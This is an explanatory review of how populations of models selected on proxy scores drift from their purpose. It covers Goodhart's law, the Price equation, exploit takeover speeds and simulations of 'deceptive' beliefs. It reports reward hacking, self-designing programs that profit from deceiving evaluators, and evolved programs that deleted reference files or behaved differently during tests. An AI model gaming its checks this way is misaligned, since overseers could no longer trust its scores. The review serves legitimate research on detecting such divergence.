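# How fast populations of models selected on a proxy measure diverge from its purpose, and how to detect this early

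## Selecting models on a proxy, and what divergence means

Developers of machine-learning systems usually produce many variants of a model, program or prompt, score them, keep the best and derive the next variants from those. The score might be accuracy on a test set, clicks, profit or an automated judge's rating. It is easy to measure and stands in for something much harder to establish, such as whether the answers are true or whether customers got what they needed. Over many rounds, a population of variants can keep improving on the score while getting worse at what the score stands for. Biologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this process, but their terms only partly agree, so this section begins with definitions.

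### Variation, heredity and selection

R. C. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: members of a population differ, members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in those rates. While all three hold, the population changes. The conditions don't require scarcity. Two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth, for example, undergo selection if their division times differ. The conditions also don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so files on a server can meet them as well as cells can.

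In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites a prompt or program, keeping much of the parent's text, and the search procedure discards low scorers. In hyperparameter tuning, an engineer trains fifty copies of a model with different training settings, such as the learning rate, keeps the one that scores best on held-out data, and tries settings near the winner's in the next round. A single round has variation and selection but no heredity, so improvements cannot accumulate. In A/B testing, a company shows two versions of a model to random groups of users, keeps the one that brings more return visits, for example, and builds its next candidate from it. In markets, selection can happen without anyone choosing. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which altered copies of profitable agents replaced agents that went bankrupt.

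An equation that biologists owe to George Price splits any such change into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it in this form, with z for any trait and w for the number of copies a member leaves relative to the average:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance term is the change in the average due to selection, which occurs because members with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term is the change due to transmission, which occurs because copies differ from their parents. For example, suppose four programs have quality 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. Keeping the top two and copying each twice raises the average to 7, so selection contributes +2. If copying introduces faults that lower every copy's quality by half a point, transmission contributes −0.5 and the new average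 is 6.5.

If z is usefulness to the designers, a population can get worse in two separate ways. Either the less useful members leave the most copies, or copying itself makes members less useful. A *neutral control* distinguishes the two. It is a comparison run with the same copying and variation, but chance alone decides which members survive, so the covariance is zero on average and only transmission remains. The control is important when a language model does the rewriting, because its rewrites may be biased, for instance towards longer prompts. The covariance term also covers traits that nobody scores. If long answers score well, selection on the score makes answers longer, and length is then a *correlated trait*.

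### Proxy, purpose and reference measure

The *proxy* is the measurable score that developers or markets use to select models. The *purpose* is what the designers want, which the proxy is meant to represent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a true objective and a proxy reward, and calls the difference between them the proxy gap.

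Nobody can observe the purpose directly, so a study of divergence needs a *reference measure*: a separate and usually more expensive measurement of the purpose that isn't used in selection, such as expert grades on a sample of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they built a substitute. They took a large reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer) and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on labels from this "gold" model, selected answers with the smaller models, and recorded the gold model's score at every stage. This design gives clean curves but, as they acknowledge, leaves out one source of error, because the gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for what people want. If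 a company starts choosing models by their expert grades, those grades become part of the proxy and can no longer serve as a reference measure.

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a model's proxy score affects whether it stays in the population. An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises the proxy score without serving the purpose. A *takeover* is the spread of an exploit from a rare variant to the majority of the population.

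### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

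Several mechanisms fit under that sentence. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest scores also picks the most flattering measurement errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes candidates into a range where the relation between score and purpose, observed on ordinary candidates, no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that cuts the link, as a teacher does who alters the marks.
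- Adversarial: another party with goals of its own bends the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) tale of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. The paper describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply once selection leaves the familiar range. This makes early detection difficult, because measurements from the familiar range may contain no warning.

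The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping, arguing that the regressional form hardly resembles what the original law was about and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection matters in practice because regressional error on its own need not harm anyone.

### Three outcomes under one name

Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread. A winner that scores ten points above average on the proxy is then, in expectation, five points better in true quality. Gao and colleagues derive this result for the regressional form of Goodhart's law and conclude that if such errors were the only problem, the reference score would have to rise whenever the proxy rose. Selecting on the proxy would therefore still be right, but a developer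 who promised the full ten points would be overstating the expected gain.

In the next outcome, performance on the purpose stops improving while the proxy keeps rising, so each further round of selection adds only error. In the worst outcome, performance on the purpose falls, and the developer would have done better to stop earlier. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall and attribute most of it to the extremal form. They use answer length as an illustration. Longer answers are better up to a point, but the reward model scores longer answers higher at any length, so selection continues past that point.

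Majka and El-Mhamdi define the three outcomes formally. A case is "benign" if the average value of the purpose among selected candidates still approaches its maximum, "weak" if it stays below some bound lower than the maximum, and "strong" if it approaches its minimum. These definitions describe the limit of ever harder selection, so they don't specify how soon divergence appears. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had used the labels differently, with "weak" for over-optimisation that is useless to the goal and "strong" for over-optimisation that harms it. The later paper treats its benign case as a special case of the earlier "weak" one.

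Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in the benign case, when purpose and error both follow bell curves and the purpose varies more, the correlation between proxy and purpose *among the selected candidates* shrinks to zero as the selection threshold rises, even though their average quality keeps growing. The selected candidates all have nearly the same score, so the score can no longer be used to rank them. This makes the correlation a poor warning sign, because it fades even in a healthy population.

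From here on, *divergence* means that the proxy keeps rising while the reference measure stalls or falls. A selected model with an inflated proxy score does not by itself count as divergence. "Reward hacking" has a narrower formal sense, in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective. This corresponds only to the case where the reference measure falls.

The word "drift" has conflicting meanings. In population genetics it means random change in a finite population, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies that sense to successive generations of models. Frank, following the convention for stochastic equations, uses it for the *non*-random part of a change. Below, it means divergence between the proxy and its purpose while the population continues to follow the proxy closely. A monitor that checks only whether models still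 do well on the score they were selected for will therefore not detect it. Model collapse, the decay that occurs when each generation trains on the previous one's output, is a separate problem because it does not require selection on a score.

### Units of speed

Studies report speed in generations, in candidates compared, in training steps or in distance from the starting model.

Generations differ in how strongly they select. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the better half of a population puts the parents' average 0.8 standard deviations above the old mean, while keeping only the best of 1,000 puts it about 3.2 above. Counting candidates instead doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can compare 1,000 candidates at once or twenty in each of fifty generations, and only the second procedure can reach variants that no first-round candidate resembled. Training steps also vary,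 both in the size of each update and in how much data goes into it.

Distance from the starting model looks more universal, although Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. It is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to outputs and is expressed in nats. (This is unrelated to divergence in the sense above.) Changes that are irrelevant to the reward can increase KL, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour and add little KL. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. KL then depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps and was far higher than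 in best-of-n for comparable gains and comparable damage. The two methods looked more alike when the reference score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak reference score.

Forty generations in one study and four hundred training steps in another are therefore measured on different scales, and no general factor converts one into the other.

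### Every onset depends on a threshold

The *onset* is the generation or step at which divergence, or an exploit, passes a stated threshold, so it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. One option is the first measurable gap between proxy and reference, but regressional error alone opens such a gap almost at once. The peak of the reference score is a better choice, though an observer can recognise it only some time after it has passed. A third option is the point where the reference score falls back to its starting level. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, this point lies at four times the KL distance of the peak. If the peak came at 19 candidates, the score would return to its starting level at about 8,000.

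The same choice affects how good a monitor looks. Its *lead time* is the number of generations or steps between its alarm and the onset, so a researcher can lengthen it without changing the monitor by choosing a threshold that is crossed later. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of healthy runs or models that a monitor flags, also depends on which ones the researcher counts as healthy.

### Reinforcement learning as selection inside one model

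Reinforcement learning may involve only one model. The model produces many answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Biologists describe selection among variants with the replicator equation, in which a variant's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats this equation as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps become very small, a result that goes back to Börgers and Sarin (1997).

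Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this process in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on transcripts of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carries the label A and refuses under label B; Bob does the reverse. Afterward, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on label-A questions alone, rewarding correct answers but not the character's name. Alice's share rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, on the same underlying questions. The model could still answer these questions, but the training had changed which character it answered as. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

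Even in simple mathematical models, gradient training does not exactly match the replicator equation. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit variants keep their ratio indefinitely. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in an idealised mixture under gradient training, when two behaviours tie for the highest reward and others earn less, the more frequent of the two pulls ahead. Their equations also imply that rare behaviours spread slowly at first. With two behaviours and a fixed difference in reward, the better one's odds grow about 25 times more slowly at a share of 1% than at 50%, whereas the replicator equation gives the same rate at both. On this account, an exploit could stay rare for a long stretch of training and then take over quickly. Practical algorithms rescale their updates in ways that the idealisation omits, so how far these results apply to them is an empirical question.

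The idealised mixture also holds its component behaviours fixed, while real training alters them and may assemble new ones. Nor is the variation blind, because gradient methods bias each change towards improvement. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers this objection and replies that breeders also steer variation while still selecting. It argues that the process still meets Lewontin's conditions, even if nobody would call it natural selection. Frank fits natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms into one equation, but he describes it as a notational partition of change, which cannot predict how fast change happens.

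The more important difference is where new variation comes from. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes training a network as a single selection from a huge initial stock of variation, with no way to generate new variation locally, because pressure in a new direction acts on the entire network. An evolving population keeps its variants in separate bodies or files, so if one lineage picks up an exploit, the developer can delete that lineage and continue from the others. In a single model, the exploit and the useful behaviour share the same weights, and going back to an earlier copy discards whatever the model has learned since.

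## Theory and simulation: what sets the speed

### One round of selection

If candidates' proxy scores and purpose values are jointly normal with correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations from their means, then candidates with proxy score s have an average purpose value of r × s. A developer who keeps the top scorer of n random candidates gains, on average, i(n) on the proxy and r × i(n) on the purpose, where i(n) is the expected highest proxy score among the n candidates.

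The gain in the proxy, i(n), is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With r = 0.8, the corresponding gains in the purpose are 1.23, 2.01 and 2.59. The gap widens from 0.31 to 0.50 to 0.65, but the gain in the purpose is always 80% of the gain in the proxy, so this is again the regressional case, with no divergence at any n. A developer who stopped at 10 candidates because a gap had opened would miss more than half of the gain in the purpose available at 1,000.

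Gains also slow as the batch grows, because i(n) increases roughly as the square root of 2 log n. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 to the expected score, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73.

The calculation treats r as fixed, but a learned proxy is only as good as its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling from the amount of data. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with spread σ. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, and K is the allowed KL distance from the starting model. They prove that no selection rule can gain more true reward than

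σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the data term is 6.4 nats, about the KL of choosing the best of 1,600. Harder selection can still raise the proxy, but it does not raise the ceiling on the purpose. Raising the data term by one nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the truth and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The predicted form fitted well, with R² between 97% and 99%. The bound alone explains only why the purpose stops improving, so the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, which rise and then fall, require a further cause.

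### When harder selection lowers the purpose

An inaccurate proxy is not enough to cause a fall in the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong by the same amount, so the ranking is perfect and best-of-n selection does no systematic harm. The size of the gap between the proxy and the reference measure is therefore uninformative on its own. Wahi suggests that researchers can also report the change in the gap since the start, but always alongside both scores.

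The purpose falls from the first round if its covariance with the proxy is negative. If the proxy is the purpose plus an error, this covariance equals the variance of the purpose plus the covariance of purpose and error. It is therefore negative only if the errors covary negatively with the purpose strongly enough to outweigh the purpose's variance. For example, the errors might have three times the spread of the purpose and correlate with it at −0.5, as might happen if the most flattering answers tend to be the least accurate. The proxy then correlates with the purpose at −0.19, and choosing the best of 100 by proxy lowers the purpose by about half a standard deviation.

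Errors unrelated to the purpose can also undo its gains if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a rule that accepts only candidates above a proxy threshold, assuming that error and purpose are independent. If the error's tail is light enough and the purpose has no upper bound, the expected purpose of accepted candidates grows indefinitely as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the purpose has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected purpose eventually returns to the average of unselected candidates, because an extremely high score most likely comes from a huge error added to an ordinary purpose value. Any improvement from moderate selection is then lost as selection becomes harder.

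If the error is independent of the purpose, over-optimisation does not push the purpose below its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had attributed the difference between useless and harmful over-optimisation to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the dependence between error and purpose also matters. In one of their examples, the purpose follows an exponential distribution, and large errors are more likely where the purpose is small. Maximising the proxy then drives the purpose to zero, its lowest possible value.

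Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from its starting version. It can do this by behaving like the starting version almost always and, on rare occasions, producing an output with an enormous reward. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, and a monitor that tracks only KL could miss it.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have such tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did a smaller model's scores for random text. They also searched directly for high-reward text. Inserting the best text they found into 1% of outputs would have added 13 nats of KL and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, but they cover only two fairly small reward models and measure the reward, so the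 error can only be inferred. Kwa and colleagues add that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice and that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. A developer who selects on profit or clicks can't assume that the result for reward models carries over.

A proxy may also work well on ordinary candidates and fail on rare ones. Suppose the score equals true quality, except that one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that adds 20 standard deviations to its score without affecting its quality. A batch of 100 usually contains no exploit, so the top scorer is usually the best candidate. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one exploit 63% of the time, and the winner then has roughly average quality. The table compares this case with the two correlations used above.

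| Candidates | Purpose of winner, r = 0.8 | Purpose of winner, r = −0.19 | Purpose of winner, rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | −0.29 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.01 | −0.47 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | −0.61 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | −0.73 | 1.50 |

With the rare exploit, the proxy is almost perfect until shortly before it fails. Nine in ten batches of 100 contain no candidate with the exploit, so the correlation a developer measures on them gives no warning. The slight recovery at 10,000 candidates occurs because about ten of them have the exploit, and selecting by score again finds the best of these.

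In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) classify how the true reward can change as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and related methods. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak of the rise-then-fall curve the hacking threshold, which corresponds to an onset defined by the peak of the reference measure. They also offer an algorithm that finds this threshold from true-reward scores for a sample of outputs.

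Their central theorem, that any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one turning point, is too general. In the rare-exploit example, shifted and capped to meet those conditions, the true reward peaks near 100 candidates, falls and then rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if average quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. A proxy with several separate flaws may not meet this condition, so a developer who has passed one turning point can't be sure that it was the last.

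### From one round to many generations

Over many generations, the speed also depends on how faithfully copies reproduce their parents and how much variation each round leaves for the next. The Price equation accounts for both. Applied to the purpose, its selection term is the covariance between relative copy number and purpose, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. This limits how far selection can shift the average purpose in one generation. If the better half of a population leaves two copies each and the rest leave none, relative copy number has a standard deviation of 1, so the limit is one standard deviation of the purpose. If one winner out of 100 supplies the entire next generation, the limit is almost ten standard deviations.

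*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a similar result for reproduction itself from the Price equation, as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. With exact copying, mean fitness (the average rate of reproduction) rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. Once all members of a population reproduce equally well, selection has no further effect, and their average performance on the intended purpose can change only through copying errors or chance.

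Plant and animal breeders predict the response to selection with

R = h² S

S is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents' average score exceeds the population's. The heritability h² is the fraction of this advantage that reappears in the offspring. It is below 1 even when the offspring are exact copies of a file, because part of a high score is luck with particular test questions or customers, and that luck does not carry over to the copies. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, h² is 0.5, and choosing parents that score 0.8 standard deviations above average raises the next generation's average score by only 0.4 standard deviations.

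Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, worked with several traits at once:

Δz̄ = G β

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the trait averages, G is the table of heritable variances and covariances, and β gives the effect of each trait on reproduction with the others held constant. If only the proxy affects reproduction, the purpose changes in proportion to its *heritable* covariance with the proxy, a change called the correlated response. Its sign can differ from the sign of the correlation across today's models. For instance, teams with more computing power may get higher scores and more useful models, while the inherited changes in wording raise scores but reduce usefulness.

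In the same example, the selection differential is 0.8, the heritable score variance is 0.5 and the total variances are 1. If the heritable covariance between score and purpose is 0.2, performance on the purpose rises by 0.16 per generation. If the covariance is −0.1, it falls by 0.08 per generation. In this second case, after ten generations the score has risen by 4 standard deviations and performance on the purpose has fallen by 0.8, but the loss would be hard to detect in any single generation.

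Such forecasts assume that G stays constant, which becomes less plausible with each generation. If proxy and purpose are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, keeping the half of candidates with the highest proxy scores immediately lowers the correlation to 0.63. The slope of purpose on proxy stays at 0.8, so the purpose still gains as much per unit of proxy as before. This makes the slope more useful than the correlation for forecasting. But new variants can change the slope too. Once developers have adopted most of the changes that help both score and purpose, the remaining ways to raise the score may mainly be ones that harm the purpose.

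### How fast an exploit takes over

The equations above describe gradual shifts in averages. An exploit is often a single distinct variant, and simpler arithmetic describes its spread. Suppose that each member with the exploit leaves w times as many copies as each member without it. The odds, meaning carriers divided by non-carriers, then multiply by w in every generation. To go from share p₀ to share p₁ takes

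t = ln[ (p₁/(1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀/(1 − p₀)) ] / ln w

generations. Going from 0.1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 999. That takes about 10 generations if w = 2 and about 72 if w = 1.1. Much of this time passes while the exploit is too rare to notice. With w = 2, it reaches 1% after about three generations and half the population less than seven generations later. With w = 1.1, the stretch from 1% to 50% lasts 48 generations, which gives a monitor much more time.

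The selection rule largely determines w. If a developer keeps the top half and copies each survivor twice, an exploit that always puts its carrier in the top half doubles its share each generation and goes from 0.1% to 51% in nine generations. If a single winner supplies the whole next generation, an exploit carried by that winner takes over in one generation.

Unreliable copying slows the spread of an exploit and can stop it. Suppose carriers leave twice as many copies as non-carriers, but rewriting breaks the exploit in 40% of them. A rare exploit then grows by a factor of only 1.2 per generation. As it becomes common, its broken copies add to the rest of the population, and its share levels off at 20% despite its twofold advantage. Harris describes a related effect in biology, "survival of the flattest", in which a broad plateau of moderate fitness can outcompete a tall, narrow peak because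 mutation keeps pushing descendants off the peak. An exploit that depends on an exact string of text may therefore spread less than expected from its score, while one that survives paraphrase may reach its full advantage.

Chance also affects the speed, because a new exploit usually begins as one copy. If the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution, about 80% of new exploits with w = 2 escape early extinction, compared with about 18% of those with w = 1.1. Two identical populations can therefore diverge from the purpose at very different times, so one run is weak evidence of the typical speed.

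### A simulated population of beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies selection to simulated models that each hold a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value (the purpose), which can be positive or negative, and an alignment signal (the proxy), which is how well the belief does on a test. A model's fitness is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Models with higher fitness are more likely to become parents, and a parameter β sets how strongly fitness affects their chances. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive", without implying intention, if it has a negative value but a positive signal.

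In the basic version, value and signal are jointly normal with correlation r, and the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(r) / 2π

This equals 25% at r = 0, about 10% at r = 0.8 and zero at r = 1. Fifty runs at r = 0 ended with an average deceptive share of 34.7%. The increase from 25% is real, since both figures measure the same share, but the average value of the beliefs, which corresponds to the purpose here, ended at −0.03, close to where it started. Selection had raised the proxy by removing beliefs with negative signals, both harmless and harmful, which left a larger proportion of deceptive ones.

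Stronger selection changed the speed far more than the end point. Across all settings of β, the final average value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 and the deceptive share between 19% and 21%. At β = 15 the populations settled almost immediately. The takeover formula accounts for the difference in speed. Eicher's rule makes a model's chance of reproducing proportional to e raised to β times its fitness, so with a fitness advantage of 0.1, w is 1.1 at β = 1 and 4.5 at β = 15. The fitter model's share then takes 69 generations to grow from 0.1% to 50% at β = 1, and fewer than five at β = 15. The end point barely changes because this version has no mutation, so selection acts only on the models present at the start, and similar models tend to win at either strength.

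Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: a benign one, a nearly neutral one, and one with high signals and negative values. When the last made up 10% of the mixture, the final deceptive share was 31.8%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 10% counts only beliefs drawn from that cluster, while the 31.8% counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal. The neutral cluster lies close enough to zero to supply many of those. If, for example, every cluster had a spread of 0.5 in both directions and the other two clusters shared the remaining 90% equally, the deceptive share would be about 24% before selection, and the rise to 31.8% would be an increase of about a third. When the negative-value cluster makes up half the mixture, the same assumptions give a starting share of 51%, and the final share was 55.3%.

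With mutation, Eicher's models could acquire beliefs that their parents lacked, which gave strong selection more variation to act on. At β = 15, final fitness rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. Raising β from 1 to 15 in the mutating populations lowered the average true value slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change fitness and lowered true value by 0.06. An evaluator whose signal gradually became better correlated with value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered fitness by 0.10. The 0.05 gain in true value narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Combining updated tests, an improving evaluator and mutation raised true value by 0.12 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Eicher concludes that the combination also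 improved fitness significantly, but the results show no detectable change from the baseline (p = 0.55). Eicher did not test the three ingredients in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them were necessary. The significance tests account only for random variation between simulated runs, not for how well the simulated beliefs represent real models.

### Systems that design their own successors

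Harris replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of programs, because random mutation poorly describes a system that deliberately writes its successor. Each program designs its descendants with fixed probabilities, humans decide how much computing power each one gets, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. The model leaves out communication between programs, merged code, and programs that adjust their designs to what humans or rivals do.

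Harris shows that, without further assumptions, fitness need not increase, because each program might design a worse successor. Long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent, the average growth factor of a program's whole line of descent. A program that reproduces slowly now but designs excellent successors can eventually displace one that is currently ahead.

To guarantee progress, Harris adds two conditions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only reproduces itself. He proves that mean fitness then converges to the highest value the tree can reach, and that nearly the whole population gets close to it. If expected usefulness is a continuous function of fitness, average usefulness converges to its level at maximum fitness, whether that is high or low. If usefulness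 rises with fitness up to a point and then declines, the population ends on the declining part.

Suppose fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. Harris proves that, under the same two conditions, selection then maximises both traits. The proof depends on there being no trade-off. If deception used up resources that capability needed, or if evaluators penalised it often enough, the fittest reachable program might be less deceptive. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective task performance, which could remove the specific advantage of deceiving human judges but, he says, would not eliminate reward hacking. All these theorems concern limits after unlimited time and do not give a number of generations.

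Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, do obtain speeds, but for a much simpler setting. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation chance determines which one succeeds. Only those who chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of its members choosing each action matches the action's probability of success. In the numerical example, this probability jumps from 0.40 to 0.60 for one action when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new conditions.

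Their first theorem covers selection alone. The rare lineage has a growth advantage Δ, here 0.081 per generation, and the time it takes to spread is proportional to log(1/share)/Δ. For a starting share of one in 10,000, this expression equals about 114 generations, as does the takeover formula for w = 1.084. In simulations, the population needed about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of its growth shortfall.

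The next two theorems add inherited learning and then deliberate search. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining distance to the best behaviour and passes on the improvement, the simulated time drops to 22 generations and no longer depends on a rare lineage. If the agent also generates variants of itself and an evaluator keeps the best, the time is 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. The fourth theorem ranks search first, learning second and selection alone third. This ranking requires learning to close more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the remaining distance per generation. That threshold is 7.8% here, so the chosen 10% is only slightly above it. Much of the advantage of search comes from the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator recognises the best one.

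Their fifth theorem assumes the evaluator has a wrong target. The agent approaches that target at the same speed as it would approach the right one, and reaches it sooner when there are more variants. Its true performance settles below the optimum.

The position of the wrong target determines what an observer would see. With Lo and Zhao's numbers, the agent starts at 0.40 and the true optimum is 0.60. If the wrong target is 0.55, true performance improves and then stalls slightly short of the best. If it is 0.30, true performance deteriorates from the first generation. If it is 0.80, the agent passes through the optimum after about two generations when each produces one variant, or about one generation when each produces ten, and ends up performing worse than at the start. During that first generation or two, the reference measure improves along with the proxy, so an observer could not distinguish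 this case from success.

Lo and Zhao also prove that the population as a whole eventually recovers. Some individuals behave correctly throughout, and their descendants slowly displace the misdirected lineage because natural selection in the model depends on real outcomes. With a target of 0.55, the correct lineage's advantage shrinks to about 0.005 per generation, and it would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. This correction does not occur where developers or markets select on the proxy itself.

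### What the equations leave to measurement

Every speed calculated above depends on an assumed value. The same exploit takes over in 10 generations if w is 2 and in 72 if w is 1.1, and the theorems don't determine which value is realistic for a prompt optimiser or a market of trading agents. Harris's lineage exponents are even harder to obtain, since they depend on descendants that don't exist yet. A simulation with assumed parameters can show that an outcome is possible and which quantities it is sensitive to, but not how often it occurs in real populations.

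The takeover formula also leaves out the time before the first exploit appears. Suppose one rewrite in 100,000 produces an exploit with w = 2. In a search that makes 100 rewrites per generation, the first exploit would take 1,000 generations to appear on average. If that copy survives, it would spread from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations. With 10,000 rewrites per generation, the first exploit would appear after about ten generations on average, but would then need about 13 to spread from a single copy to half the population. To estimate when a takeover will start, a researcher needs to know how often rewrites produce exploits, and only experiments with real systems can measure that rate.

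## Evolutionary search over programs, prompts and designs

Evolutionary computation has the longest record of exploits in real searches, going back more than thirty years. Researchers in this field usually judge candidates by an automatic evaluator alone. Few of their accounts of exploits give the generation in which the exploit appeared, and fewer give the number of searches that ran without one.

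### Early cases, 1994 to 2015

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' own accounts of searches that surprised them. In one of the oldest, from 1994, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed over land. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, so Sims then let each body settle before measuring its speed. Another account describes an automatic repair system meant to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the winning program could pass by returning an empty list.

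In a third case, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of reference files. After several generations, many programs that plainly didn't work suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the reference files, and the evaluator gave full marks whenever there were no files to compare against. This made the score meaningless for the whole population at once, so the program that deleted the files gained no reproductive advantage over the others. The takeover formula therefore does not describe this case.

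To prevent a population of self-copying programs from evolving faster replication, Charles Ofria timed each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test environment used different inputs from the normal one and the surviving programs did not replicate when they received the test inputs. After Ofria made the inputs match, programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their replication only at random, so some passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment. The programs were far too simple to detect the test, but removing those that failed it was enough to favour programs that behaved differently during it.

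In a related experiment, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*) evolved images, selecting them by how confidently a trained classifier assigned them to a category. Human judgment of the images was the reference measure. With a classifier of handwritten digits, evolving the pixels directly took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, an image that looked like static to a person but that the classifier accepted with at least 99.99% confidence. The same procedure was much slower with a classifier of 1,000 kinds of photographed object. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, although 45 categories had passed 99%.

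They then evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, instead of evolving pixels directly, and median confidence for the photographed objects reached 88% after 5,000 generations. The classifier and the score were unchanged, so the difference in speed came from the variants that the search could produce. A generation count from one search may therefore not apply to another, even when both use the same evaluator.

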